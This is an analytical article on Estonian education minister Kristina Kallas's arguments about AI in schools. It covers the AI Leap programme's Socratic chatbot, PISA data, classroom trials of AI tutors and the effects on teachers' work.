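# Kristina Kallas on the benefits and risks of AI for learning

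## Who is Kristina Kallas, and why does she want AI in schools?

Kristina Kallas is an Estonian political scientist and politician who has been Minister of Education and Research since April 2023. She studied history at the University of Tartu and the Central European University in Hungary, then took a doctorate in political science at Tartu in 2016, according to BMBWF's *Kristina Kallas* (2023), a CV on an Austrian education ministry website. She says in St. Gallen Business Review's *Kristina Kallas on Core Skills, AI and the Failures of European Education*, an undated interview, that she worked and taught at Tartu for more than 20 years. Her research dealt mainly with interethnic relations, nationalism and the rights of Russian-speaking minorities, not the psychology of learning. She belongs to the liberal party Eesti 200. Õpetajate Leht's *Kristina Kallas* (2026), an October interview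 in the Estonian teachers' newspaper, put her remaining time in office at about half a year, so her term should end in spring 2027. She told the paper that she had started exactly two reforms, the move of all schools to teaching in Estonian and compulsory education to the age of 18, and did not include AI, for which she is probably better known abroad.

AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) is the national programme behind that reputation. President Alar Karis initiated it, and the ministry and private donors each pay half. It trains upper secondary teachers in AI and gives their students, who are roughly 16 to 19, accounts on a chatbot that tends to reply with questions. Published figures differ, mostly because some are plans and others are counts. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025), published in February 2025, gave a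 start date of 1 September 2025, with 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers. Another 38,000 students were to join a year later, which explains the total of nearly 58,000 in e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*. Teachers received their accounts from August 2025. Students had to wait because Estonia had no rules to protect minors' data, as ERR News reported in *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*. Estonia changed the law in December 2025, and students got access from late January 2026, according to Apolitical's case study *AI Leap*. By May 2026, TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs the programme, had invited 19,674 students, of whom 12,417 had opened an account.

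### The argument

Kallas divides mental work into lower and higher kinds, a division similar to one teachers know from Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals that the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956. Its revised form has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. A student remembers when stating what a percentage is, applies when working out a discount, and evaluates when noticing that a headline about crime doubling rests on a rise from two cases to four. Higher-order thinking means the top three levels, though Kallas uses such phrases more loosely. In *AI challenges humanity to develop higher cognitive skills, says Estonian minister*, Anam Rizvi's January 2024 interview for the Emirati newspaper The National, she counts "understanding" and "interpreting" among the capacities that people must raise, and both are on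 the taxonomy's second level.

Kallas also relies on the term cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list. She uses it only for the harmful case, in which the student no longer does the thinking. *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026), in the Estonian Human Development Report, similarly warns that excessive and passive use of AI may weaken study habits and critical thinking, and leave learners less able to acquire knowledge actively.

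Her argument starts from the labour market. In May 2024, she told the technology news site TNGlobal that automation would take over mental as well as physical jobs. The jobs replacing them would need people who can direct their own learning, work with others and reflect on how they think. She therefore wants schools to teach more demanding skills. She had earlier told Rizvi that curricula should describe skills such as critical thinking, ethics and teamwork, and that AI should free time in the school day for what she called "higher cognitive processes".

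In June 2025, Kallas told Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Behind the Story* that students left to use AI on their own were "using it for replacing their own learning". She said that letting this continue was "a much bigger risk" than introducing AI under teachers' supervision. In her view, students will use AI whether or not schools adopt it, and a government can only influence how they use it.

The first step is incomplete because chatbots can also do work at the higher levels of Bloom's ranking, such as comparing arguments, assessing evidence and writing essays. Students can therefore hand over that work too, instead of moving up to it while machines handle the lower levels. A sounder argument is that people need higher-order thinking to judge what a machine produces, whatever the level of the work. Kallas moves towards this argument in the St. Gallen interview, where she says she wants students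 to detect bias and identify false information.

She does not think schools can skip the lower levels, either. In the same interview she said that communication and teamwork cannot develop properly "without solid foundations", and that a 15-year-old who cannot calculate percentages lacks basic competence. An adult who has mastered percentages loses little by leaving them to a machine, but her view limits how much routine work she can let a machine do for someone who is still learning it.

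### "Evolutionary pressure"

Kallas has described AI as a push towards human evolution since at least January 2024. She was hopeful at first, telling Rizvi that AI was "pushing us" towards higher cognitive skills and that future generations would think at a much higher level than their grandparents had. That May she told TNGlobal that AI exerts "evolutionary pressure on the human species" and also offers ways to respond to it. She compared the arrival of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the emergence of language, and thought comparisons with fire, the wheel and gunpowder were too small. She also saw an opportunity for a country as small as Estonia, because "it's the fastest and smartest who win".

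In a speech in Tallinn on 9 October 2025, Kallas used the claim to argue for experiment. According to The Baltic Times' *Kallas* (2025), she said that society needs to think "faster, more systematically, and more creatively", and stressed that Estonia does not have all the answers. She was most pessimistic in the St. Gallen interview, which must date from after the announcement of AI Leap. She said there that either people develop stronger analytical abilities, or "we risk humans degrading cognitively while machines become more capable". In 2026 she told a Romanian magazine that students must learn to think "deeper and faster at an earlier age" (Scoala9's *Poate inteligența artificială să îi facă pe copii mai deștepți?*, which misdates her appointment to 2024).

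After 2024, Kallas added the possibility of decline to her claim and gave less emphasis to the advantage for small, quick countries. Throughout, she argued that schools should teach more demanding thinking.

Kallas seems to mean evolution as a metaphor. In January 2024 she spoke of an evolution of "our skills and our competence levels", which schools can change. The claim would be wrong as biology, because evolution works through inheritance over many generations and a school system has a few years. The metaphor suits the later version of her claim better than the first. Pressure does not guarantee improvement, and species also lose abilities they stop using, as cave fish have lost their eyes. The metaphor makes adaptation sound urgent, but it doesn't help a minister decide whether giving students chatbots is the right adaptation or would make them lose abilities faster.

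### Estonia's results and what students already do

Foreign journalists tend to introduce Kallas by mentioning Estonia's results in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced the 2025 results on 8 September 2026 in *PISA 2025* (2026). Estonia came first in Europe in science and mathematics and second in reading, one point behind Ireland. Worldwide it placed sixth in science and eighth in mathematics and reading. Ana Tepșanu reported the next day, in *Ministra Educației din țara europeană pe locul 1 la recentele teste PISA* (2026), that Kallas credited persistent effort by everyone involved. Her motto for that effort, "aim high and work hard", goes back at least to the January 2024 interview.

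These results are not evidence for or against AI Leap, because Estonian students took the tests in spring 2025, months before teachers received accounts and most of a year before students did. Most of those tested had not yet reached grade 10, where the programme begins. The 2025 round can serve as a baseline, though the results are less reassuring than the rankings suggest. Estonia scored 499 points in reading, its lowest since it joined PISA, according to Estonian World's *Estonia remains among the world's best education systems in PISA 2025*. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026) lists weakening skills in evaluating information and combining sources among its concerns. It also reports that the share of students who read hastily and give quick, wrong answers almost doubled between 2018 and 2025.

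Reading scores fell by 12 points between 2018 and 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot explain that fall. Scores fell by another 12 points between 2022 and 2025, in three years rather than four, and chatbots may have contributed to that second fall.

The same PISA round supports the premise of Kallas's claim about unguided use, which is that students were already using AI before the state gave anyone an account. According to *Estonia* (2026), a country report from the OECD, which runs PISA, 58% of Estonian 15-year-olds used AI chatbots to help them learn at least once a week, compared with an average of 46% across OECD countries. Only 7% never or almost never used them for any of the schoolwork tasks in the questionnaire.

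The claim that students mostly use AI to replace their own work is harder to support. Some 28% frequently had a chatbot summarise a text they were supposed to read, and 23% had it draft text for written assignments. These uses come closest to cognitive offloading, and both shares are below the OECD average. A summary can also help a student who goes on to read the text, though students may under-report what their teachers would call cheating. Still, a large minority report habits that ought to worry a teacher, which is enough to justify doing something.

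Estonian schools were also giving students some guidance on the technology. In the same survey, 73% of students said they at least sometimes assess the quality of chatbot answers in lessons, ten percentage points above the OECD average.

### Bans, phones and the risk of doing nothing

Kallas opposed AI bans early on. In May 2024 she told TNGlobal that prohibiting ChatGPT, or paying for software to detect AI-written text, was "a waste of energy, time, and nerves", and that schools should redesign their assignments instead.

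She has a similar view of phones, which several European countries have banned from schools. Estonia leaves the decision to each school. In June 2025 she told RTÉ that children use phones for lessons, for bus timetables and to reach their parents, and that Estonians vote on them. She said it would confuse young people if the state wanted them to do their civic duty by phone but banned phones from school. In the St. Gallen interview she called responsible use of smartphones and social media a vital skill in itself.

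The evidence on phones is less favourable to Kallas than she implies. The OECD found that 36% of Estonian students see classmates distracted by digital devices in most or all science lessons, against 28% on average. Students in Estonian schools that ban phones were about 24% less likely to report such distraction. This is a correlation, and schools with bans may be stricter in other ways. Distraction was associated with lower science scores in most countries, but not significantly so in Estonia. Some schools have used the freedom Kallas defends to ban phones, which she advises against. In 2025, 26% of students attended a school with a ban, up from 15% in 2022.

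The phone figures apply only partly to chatbots. Banning phones at school can make lessons calmer, but a school cannot stop students from using chatbots at home, where they do much of their homework. Kallas is therefore right that a school ban on AI cannot be enough.

A school chatbot may not replace the harmful use, because students can use it in class and ordinary ChatGPT at night. Ivo Visak, who heads the AI Leap foundation, raised this problem before students had access to the school chatbot, telling ERR News that they already carried a device that "answers everything". He has described the school version as an alternative to commercial chatbots, which students can still use.

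The first figures support his concern. According to TI-Hüpe, 5,705 students used the school chatbot in May 2026, or 29% of those invited. The foundation had hoped 80% of invited students would open an account and 60% of account holders would use it each month; the actual figures were about 63% and 46%. In a spring survey of 182 students, overall satisfaction was 3.07 against a target of 4.2, and one of the main complaints was that ordinary ChatGPT is better. The sample is small, and four months is a short time for a habit to change. More importantly, the account figures don't show whether students who used the school chatbot used ordinary ones any less.

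Kallas would reply that nobody can control this use and that waiting is worse. "I don't think you can 100% regulate it," she told RTÉ, and without a national programme there would be "a lot of unsupervised learning with AI anyway". This is a good answer to a government that proposes only a ban, or nothing at all, but a weaker one to a government that would train teachers and change assignments without issuing student accounts. Such a policy would keep the part that Kallas calls crucial, making teachers competent in how AI works and affects learning. Estonia had roughly this arrangement from August 2025 to January 2026, though only because the data protection rules were late.

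"Supervised" is also an overstatement, because students may use their accounts at home on their own devices, where no teacher is watching. Supervision there has to come from the assignment and how the chatbot behaves. Equal access is one reason to provide the accounts anyway. The other has to be that a chatbot built for learning helps students more than the one they already have.

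## What should a chatbot do for a student?

Kallas wants a chatbot to act as a tutor that makes a student think. In April 2026 Scoala9 summarised her idea of it as a colleague who helps someone prepare for an exam. Estonian upper secondary schools have a Socratic chatbot, which replies with questions, hints and counter-arguments. An ordinary chatbot, such as the public version of ChatGPT, gives a full answer straight away.

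In an invented example, a student knows that a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, and asks how far it needs at 20 metres per second if it brakes equally hard. An ordinary chatbot replies that the car needs 40 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A Socratic chatbot asks the student to guess. The student guesses 20 metres, since the speed has doubled. The chatbot then asks how long the car takes to stop and what its average speed is while it brakes. The student works out that both have doubled, so the distance is four times as long, and changes the guess to 40 metres.

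Either way the student ends up with the right number, but only the Socratic exchange reveals the mistaken guess. It also takes longer and works only if the student knows that distance is average speed multiplied by time. A student who doesn't know that needs an explanation, and more questions will only annoy them.

The school chatbot runs on a ChatGPT model, according to Plantera's *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*, a write-up of a podcast with AI Leap's head, Ivo Visak. Standing instructions shape its behaviour. In late November 2025, Kallas told Earp in *Teacher exclusive*, a podcast for Australian teachers, that it is "master prompted not to please you automatically". Such instructions do not always work. For *AI can help your kids do more than cheat at tests*, Olson (2025) spoke to Katriin Henrietta Kriisa, a 16-year-old at one of the pilot schools. Her classmates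 had complained during a biology test that the chatbot kept asking them questions, but Kriisa said hers "just gave me answers".

Jaan Aru, a computer scientist at the University of Tartu who leads research on the school chatbot, wanted OpenAI to go further and change the model itself. He told Olson that a chatbot's pleasantness hinders learning, because "you learn only when it's a bit hard". Kallas argues for the Socratic version on the same grounds.

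### The speech it would not write

Kallas has tried the school chatbot on her own work. She told Earp that she sometimes gives five or six speeches a week and uses AI to prepare them. She usually describes the audience and occasion and asks for a draft. The draft is often too general, so she picks out the points that matter and develops them with the chatbot.

At ten o'clock one evening, Kallas had two speeches to write for the next day, when two university rectors were taking office. She asked the school chatbot to write one as if it were Estonia's Minister of Education. It refused, saying it was not the minister, and offered to help her find ideas. She accepted, and it asked what she wanted to talk about and which aspects of Estonian higher education, or of that university, were critical. She said the exchange "forced me to do deeper thinking for that speech".

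The story shows what Kallas values in the tool, but it is a weaker guide to what happens with students. She had worked at a university for two decades, so she had plenty to say once the chatbot asked. A 16-year-old with an essay due on a subject they barely know may have no answer to "what do you want to talk about?". Kallas also had to deliver the speech in public under her own name, so she had a strong reason to care about its content. Her usual method, which produced a draft that was too general, had also made her think, and she could see what was wrong with the draft because she knew the subject.

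### Prompts for physics homework

In her physics example, from the Scoala9 interview, the teacher has a larger role. Students find the formulas and rules of physics hard to understand and remember, even after a lesson. Kallas suggests that the teacher explain a rule in class and then give students a list of prompts (requests to type into a chatbot) to use at home. "Kids will be confirming what they have learned at school," she said. The teacher has to supply the list because education "can go astray if kids use prompts with no guidance". She added that students with such a list do not feel they are cheating.

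Kallas gave no sample prompts, but Olson describes one from an Estonian English lesson. The teacher had students ask ChatGPT for deeper and deeper questions about a novel, and for "only questions that help me think". A physics teacher could ask for three braking problems and a check of the student's reasoning after each. Prompts like these make an ordinary chatbot behave like a Socratic one with little effort, but the student can undo this at any time by asking for the answer.

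In the same interview, Kallas described a more ambitious arrangement in which students learn and understand "the new thing" at home with AI, then spend the lesson analysing it. In the physics example, the teacher explains first, which is safer because students can then compare the chatbot's explanation with the teacher's. A beginner who starts with the chatbot has little chance of noticing that it has made a mistake or skipped a step.

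### Personalised learning

Before AI Leap existed, Kallas talked more about personalised learning, in which tasks and feedback fit what each student already knows and needs. She told TNGlobal in May 2024 that "the self-directed learner" is central to modern education and that technology has a supporting role. AI can map what a student knows, suggest tasks and give feedback. In physics, a program might find that a student can calculate speeds but not accelerations, choose exercises on acceleration, and comment on each attempt.

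Estonia was then building a national system of this kind. Kallas said it would use records of each student's learning to suggest improvements automatically and give teachers detailed diagnostics, while protecting students' privacy. Tallinn University was working on a model that would recommend what a student should learn next.

Kallas named the main risk when she told TNGlobal that learners may come to follow the program's order of tasks blindly. She said this would go strongly against the idea of autonomous learning, and that researchers at the University of Tartu were looking for ways to reduce such risks.

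This problem gets worse as the software improves, because students soon stop trusting a program that picks unsuitable exercises but have good reason to follow one that usually picks well. They may then learn a lot of physics but very little about planning their own study. A program could ask students to choose between several tasks and explain their choice, though some would choose badly and learn more slowly. Kallas has not said how much slower learning she would accept.

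A Socratic chatbot largely avoids this risk, because the student decides what to bring to it. But the student has to know what to ask, and those who are furthest behind often don't. The teacher's prompt list is a compromise between the two, because it gives students a starting point written by someone who knows the class.

### One click away

The main objection to giving students a Socratic chatbot is that they already have an ordinary one on their phones. In Eesti Elu's *TI-Hüpe CEO Ivo Visak*, Visak asked why a student would choose a tool that helps them learn when another "just gives them the answer instantly", and called this "a core pedagogical dilemma".

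Someone raised the same point with Kallas after a lecture in Melbourne on 27 November 2025. According to Earp, she said, much as she had on RTÉ that June, that Estonia could not control everything but was afraid to sit and wait. *Lecture notes*, a listener's account of the lecture, paraphrases a second answer, that how teachers redesign learning in the classroom matters most, not which version students use at home.

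The first answer doesn't explain why students would pick the harder tool. The second is better, but if which version students use matters less than the teaching, the specially instructed chatbot is a smaller part of the programme than its publicity suggests.

Visak's answer was about motivation. He told Eesti Elu that competing with the tools students use at home would be "a pointless effort", and that a system built around grades and test scores rewards shortcuts. His explanation is plausible, but a chatbot cannot change those incentives, and Estonian students still get grades.

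He was more hopeful after ten high schools tried the school version between October and December 2025. He told Plantera that students said they enjoyed it and trusted it more, and that many worried about the long-term effects of delegating their thinking. Despite such worries, the May 2026 figures showed that most students were not using the school chatbot.

Mike Kentz, an American educator, thinks the mistake is making AI tools optional. In *Want Students to Think With AI?* (Kentz, 2026), he reports that students who have a choice take "the chatbot in the next tab". He also tried a Socratic tutor in his own coursework and found it boring. He says he saw the beginnings of real engagement only when he required students to use AI tools and told them he would read the conversations and give feedback.

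Ordinary chatbots are changing too. Weldon reported in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026, and that the company places people in it automatically based on their estimated age. OpenAI says it designed this version to help teenagers learn and think critically. If it does, ChatGPT will do students less harm, and the school chatbot will offer less that they can't get elsewhere. But Estonian students who have turned 18 are too old for this version, and other companies' chatbots remain available to everyone.

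### What controlled trials have found

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested both kinds of chatbot in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. The teacher explained a topic, then students practised on set problems and sat an exam on similar problems without help. Dolan (2026) describes the sessions in detail in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*.

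The groups differed only in how they practiced. One had textbooks and notes. Another had an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4. A third had the same model with instructions from teachers to "provide hints to the student without directly giving them the answer", as quoted by Edutopia.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and those with the hint-giving chatbot scored 127% higher than those with textbooks. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The hint group did about as well as the textbook group.

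The lesson followed the same order as Kallas's physics example, and the result supports her warning about unguided use. Most students with the ordinary chatbot asked for the answer. They did not notice the damage and felt they had learned as much as their classmates. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

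The results give less support to Kallas's hope that a chatbot can make students think more deeply. The hints protected students from harm, but those students did no better on the exam than classmates who had studied with a textbook. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested only one tool, with fairly simple instructions.

The estimate of the harm may also be out of date. The ordinary chatbot gave correct answers only 51% of the time, while the researchers had given the hint version the solutions. Some students may have done badly because they had practised with wrong answers. Today's models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, though students are also more tempted to copy reliable answers.

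A more recent experiment found that an ordinary chatbot can help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the rooms allowed AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students from those rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

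How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most asked it to explain things and kept an advantage, but the gains faded for the 9% of AI users who mainly had it write for them. That group was small, and students chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits one part of Kallas's answer in Melbourne, that the version students use is not what matters most. The experiment did not test the other part, about how teachers redesign learning.

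The result also counts against the assumption that students left alone with ChatGPT will mostly avoid learning. But these were supervised undergraduates who knew a test was coming, and both groups spent the same time on the task, whereas a teenager at home can take the answer and stop working.

The best results for Socratic questioning come from a trial in five UK secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025). In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 used Eedi's mathematics website. When a student got a question wrong, the website offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model instructed to guide students by asking questions. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it.

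| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on second try | First question of next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the most relevant to Kallas because it shows whether students could apply what they had learned to something new. LearnLM's lead over human tutors there is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its lead over written hints is much more certain. Google developed the model and helped run the trial, so an independent repeat would be useful.

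The supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with at most one or two characters changed. When they stepped in, they most often did so to adjust the pace so that students wouldn't get frustrated. One tutor described children who had found the answer and wanted to move on but kept getting prompts from the model to explain it. When a student uses a Socratic chatbot alone, nobody is there to make that adjustment.

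In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied what happens when a school provides such a tutor and leaves students to use it. For two school years, 18 middle schools in Tennessee gave some grades the exercise website Khan Academy during remedial mathematics sessions, along with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. The researchers chose the grades for each group at random.

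The grades with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more in a school year than the comparison grades, which is a small effect. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would predict a similar gain, so this one probably came from the exercises, which the website matched to each student's test scores. The result modestly supports the personalised learning Kallas described in 2024, but gives no support for the Socratic chatbot. Many students in the comparison grades also used adaptive software, so the value of personalisation itself is hard to isolate.

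Students rarely used the chatbot as a tutor. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat. Almost all students tried it, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

These students were younger than those in AI Leap and behind in mathematics, so Estonian 17-year-olds may engage more with a tutor. But the result suggests that the one-click objection is too narrow, because students ignored the Socratic tutor even in timetabled lessons with a teacher in the room, where an answer-giving chatbot was presumably harder to reach than at home.

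In the UK trial, by contrast, the chat opened automatically after a mistake, and Oreopoulos and Low note that the website presented the tutor to students as human. Opening the chat is not enough to get students to use it more. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

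## How does she think teachers' work must change?

Students in Tennessee mostly ignored a Socratic tutor even in scheduled lessons, so a lot depends on what teachers ask students to do. Kallas has a broader reason for putting teachers first. "I don't believe in AI-led, technology-led education," she told Earp in November 2025. She called the relationship between teacher and pupil the strongest part of an education system and said schools must keep it. In June 2025, she told RTÉ that people should put all their trust in teachers rather than technology.

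Meelis Kull, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, gives two arguments for a similar view in Õpetajate Leht's *Kõrgharidus püüab tehisaru arenguga sammu pidada* (2026). He thinks AI does not yet teach as well as people do, an argument that may not hold for long. He also says that even if AI comes to teach as well, contact with teachers and fellow students will still motivate and inspire many learners.

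### Freedom to use AI or not

For Kallas, trusting teachers means letting them decide "whether they use it in the classroom, how they use it". In the St. Gallen interview, she said more generally that teachers should choose between digital tools and pen and paper, and that politicians should not dictate methods. The state sets what students should learn. According to *Lecture notes*, she warned in Melbourne that a state which also prescribes how to teach turns teachers into clerks.

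Her schooling helps to explain this. She told Earp that students in Soviet Estonia had to memorise and repeat, and that some teachers simply followed communist doctrine. Her literature teacher kept to the permitted books but, on her own initiative and at some risk to her job, used them to make students question the society around them.

As minister, Kallas has both added and removed rules. In October 2026 she complained to Õpetajate Leht that people talked about a regulation's nine o'clock start to the school day but had not noticed how many rules it dropped, including a limit on the number of tests per week.

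Teachers' freedom to refuse AI is hard to combine with a national AI programme. If a chemistry teacher decides against AI and keeps setting the same homework, her students can still do it with a chatbot, which is the unguided use Kallas fears. Kallas told Scoala9 that teachers who design a project as they did three years ago will end up with "some kids using AI and some kids resisting it". Kallas's position is consistent only if teachers may keep AI out of their lessons but must take it into account when they set homework. The chemistry teacher could, for instance, have students write up their experiments by hand in class.

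### Training first

Kallas wanted teachers trained before students got accounts, because teachers can choose well only if they understand the technology. AI Leap began in August 2025 with two days of online lectures on what AI is, how it affects learning, and its ethical problems and biases. Teachers then met every week or two in learning groups to try things out and compare results. Larger schools formed their own groups, while some smaller ones joined with other schools in the municipality. School principals also received training.

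Kallas planned the order but not the length of the gap, which grew by several months because the data protection rules were late.

Kairit Tammets, who led a three-year project in six Estonian schools, gives a reason to continue the groups after the lectures end. In Research in Estonia's *To change how students think, start with the teachers*, she says that even teachers who know their subject very well need help designing exercises that make students think harder. The changes can be small, such as asking students to give a reason, pick a strategy or come up with a counterargument. A mathematics teacher could keep an old problem and add "explain why you chose this method". Tammets also found that teachers noticed important moments in students' learning but often did not know how to respond. Teachers therefore need support as well as trust, and Kallas told Earp that governments also owe them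 money and opportunities for professional development.

### New material at home, debate in class

Kallas wants students to learn new material at home with AI, which would leave lessons free for teamwork, presentations and discussion. Educators call this a flipped classroom. In history, students might use a chatbot at home to learn the causes of the First World War, then argue in groups about which cause mattered most. The teacher would spend less time explaining and more time listening, challenging weak arguments and correcting the chatbot's mistakes.

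The lesson depends on students having done the first part. Students who skipped it have little to say, but no one may notice if a few well-prepared classmates do most of the talking. A teacher can check by starting with a few written questions, answered without devices, though this leaves less time for discussion.

Michael Bird, who interviewed Kallas for Scoala9, describes an Estonian biology class that looks for flowers in a park, photographs them and asks ChatGPT to analyse the photos. Students get outdoors, but the chatbot may do all the identifying. The exercise would suit Kallas's aims better if students first named each plant and gave their reasons, then compared their answer with the chatbot's.

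### An outline, a defence and some interviews

Kallas's most detailed example comes from her own teaching at the University of Tartu. She told Politico's *Why Estonia is gambling on AI in schools* (2026) that she redesigned her assignments after realising that students were handing traditional coursework to AI. Her students are training to be teachers, and their task is a case study. As she explained it to Scoala9, it has three steps:

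1. The student discusses the topic with an AI, including what to focus on and what data the research needs, and prepares an outline with it.
2. The student defends the outline in front of the class in a seminar.
3. The student does the research, for example by interviewing teachers and pupils.

Suppose a student wants to know why ninth-graders skip homework, and the AI proposes a questionnaire. In the seminar, a classmate asks why pupils would admit on a form to skipping homework. A student who has thought about this might answer that the form is anonymous, or switch to interviews. If the student just pasted in the AI's plan, they have no answer, and Kallas says she can then see that the student "just did five minutes with an AI".

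The seminar gives students a reason to think during the first step, because they know they will be questioned. They also can't close it and open another tab, as they can with the Socratic chatbot. But it favours confident speakers, who may bluff their way through an outline they barely understand, while a shy student may defend a good one badly. This matters in Estonia, which is moving its Russian-language schools to teaching in Estonian, because some students would have to argue in their second language.

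Kallas said that students cannot offload arguing in groups or doing research on the ground onto AI. This is true of talking to a teacher in person, but a chatbot can invent a plausible interview, analyse a real one and write up the result. Lecturers who want to guard against this can ask for recordings or hold a second seminar on the findings.

The method also takes far more time in a school than in a university seminar. If 21 students each defend an outline for ten minutes, the class needs three and a half hours, or almost five 45-minute lessons. Group defences would be quicker, but weaker students could let stronger ones answer for them.

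### Essays and detectors

This approach leaves less room for the traditional homework essay. *Lecture notes* paraphrases Kallas as saying that if teaching stays the same, students will ask AI to write their essays. Scoala9 reports that she wants teachers to stop setting work that students can hand to AI and present as their own. An essay can still be one step in a longer task if the student then has to explain it. In Education Estonia's *AI in education*, an interviewee likewise says that when AI has written part of the homework, "there needs to be, for example, an oral exchange" to show how the student thinks.

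In 2024, Kallas called AI-text detectors a waste of effort. Two years later, she told Politico that Europe's focus on detecting AI-assisted cheating was "the wrong fight".

Simple arithmetic supports her. If a detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays, a school where 400 honest students each write ten essays a year will get 40 false accusations a year. No teacher can prove or disprove them from the text alone. A student who does cheat can rewrite a few sentences and try again.

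Teachers who abandon detectors still have to know who did the homework as long as it counts towards a grade. They can find out through oral defences or exams without AI, for example. A lecturer writing in Õpetajate Leht's *Õppejõu pilgu läbi* (2026) says questions about controlling AI use and proving authorship are necessary but not enough.

### The exams planned for 2027

According to *Lecture notes*, Estonia was developing new national exams for 2027 that would test analytical and higher-order thinking as well as subject knowledge. The listener linked the exams to Estonia's wish for evidence that AI Leap changes how students think.

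The computer-based exams now set for spring 2027 are much narrower. Daily Baltic's *Ministry defends e-exams as teachers question schools' readiness* (2026) reports that students finishing lower secondary school, at about 16, will take two of their exams on computers, English and Estonian as a second language. The ministry originally planned the change for 2024. Harno, the state board that runs the exams, offered to include the main Estonian-language exam in 2027, but the minister chose to wait until 2028, according to Õpetajate Leht's *E-eksamid on vaid viie kuu kaugusel* (2026). The mathematics exam will follow when it is ready.

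These exams cannot be used to judge whether AI Leap works, because the students taking them will not have started it. Moving an exam to a computer also doesn't make it test harder thinking. ERR News' *Estonia's trial e-exams to prep schools for full online rollout* explains that the new Estonian-language exam does add a task: students must use a source text in their writing, a skill that schools taught but exams had not tested. That task is the closest to what *Lecture notes* describes, and it is part of the computer-based exam that Kallas postponed.

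Students will take the exams in a locked browser that stops them from opening other pages. This fits her general view, because students who have to analyse a text without a chatbot at the end of grade 9 have a reason not to let one do all their analysing before then.

Kaja Sarapuu, who heads the Estonian Language Teachers Association, said that teachers did not feel involved enough and did not understand why the change was necessary. She also doubted that every school had enough computers. The complaint is awkward for Kallas, who advises other ministers to "listen to your teachers and trust them", though the postponement gives language teachers another year.

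### Less paperwork but more teachers

In May 2024 Kallas hoped that AI would save teachers time. She told TNGlobal that overload and burnout had become serious problems in Estonia, partly because teachers still did monitoring, documentation, initial analysis and written feedback by hand. If AI did this work, teachers could spend that time with students. Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems, lists lighter administrative work among the aims of AI Leap.

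In April 2026 Kallas told Scoala9 that "with AI we need more teachers, not fewer," because discussion takes longer than rote learning and one teacher cannot lead it with 40 students.

Both statements can be true, because AI can shorten one part of the job while the new way of teaching lengthens another. A teacher with five classes that each meet three times a week teaches 15 lessons. If the school splits every class in half for one of those lessons so that everyone can speak, the teacher has 20 lessons a week. AI would have to save nearly four hours a week to make up for the extra teaching, not counting preparation.

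The number of additional teachers Estonia needs depends on class size. Rizvi said the average Estonian class has 21 students, about half the number in Kallas's example. A class of 21 can hold a discussion without splitting, although upper secondary classes may be larger.

The savings will probably come slowly, at least in exams. Computers will mark at least half of the tasks in the new exams, but people will still mark essays. Alge Ilosaar, who heads Harno's assessment centre, told ERR News that AI scoring was not on the agenda for the near future.

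Estonia is also short of teachers, and both of Kallas's main reforms increase the demand for them. The first, teaching in Estonian, requires teachers who speak the language well enough, and in 2024 she said the country even lacked people to train them. The second, compulsory education to 18, keeps more teenagers in school or vocational training from autumn 2026. Universities have expanded teacher training. Eurydice's *National reforms in general school education* describes a new career model with four stages, each tied to a salary level, and this should help attract and keep teachers. Such measures take years to produce experienced teachers.

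For now, schools have to hold the extra discussions with roughly the staff they have. Kallas acknowledged to Scoala9 that Estonian teachers fear that without more colleagues, "learning with AI will become very stressful", though they do not fear that AI will replace them.

### Finding the time

Scoala9 objected that redesigning lessons is extra work too. Kallas replied that principals must make room for the learning groups within the 35 hours teachers work each week. If the groups came on top of those hours, she said, teachers would "not put their energy into this". She also thought that schools had taken over too many of parents' responsibilities, such as making sure children have slept and eaten.

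This principle is right, but it does not give teachers more time. A weekly two-hour meeting would take almost 6% of a 35-hour week, so a principal who schedules one has to cancel something else. Parents are unlikely to take back enough responsibility soon enough to free that time.

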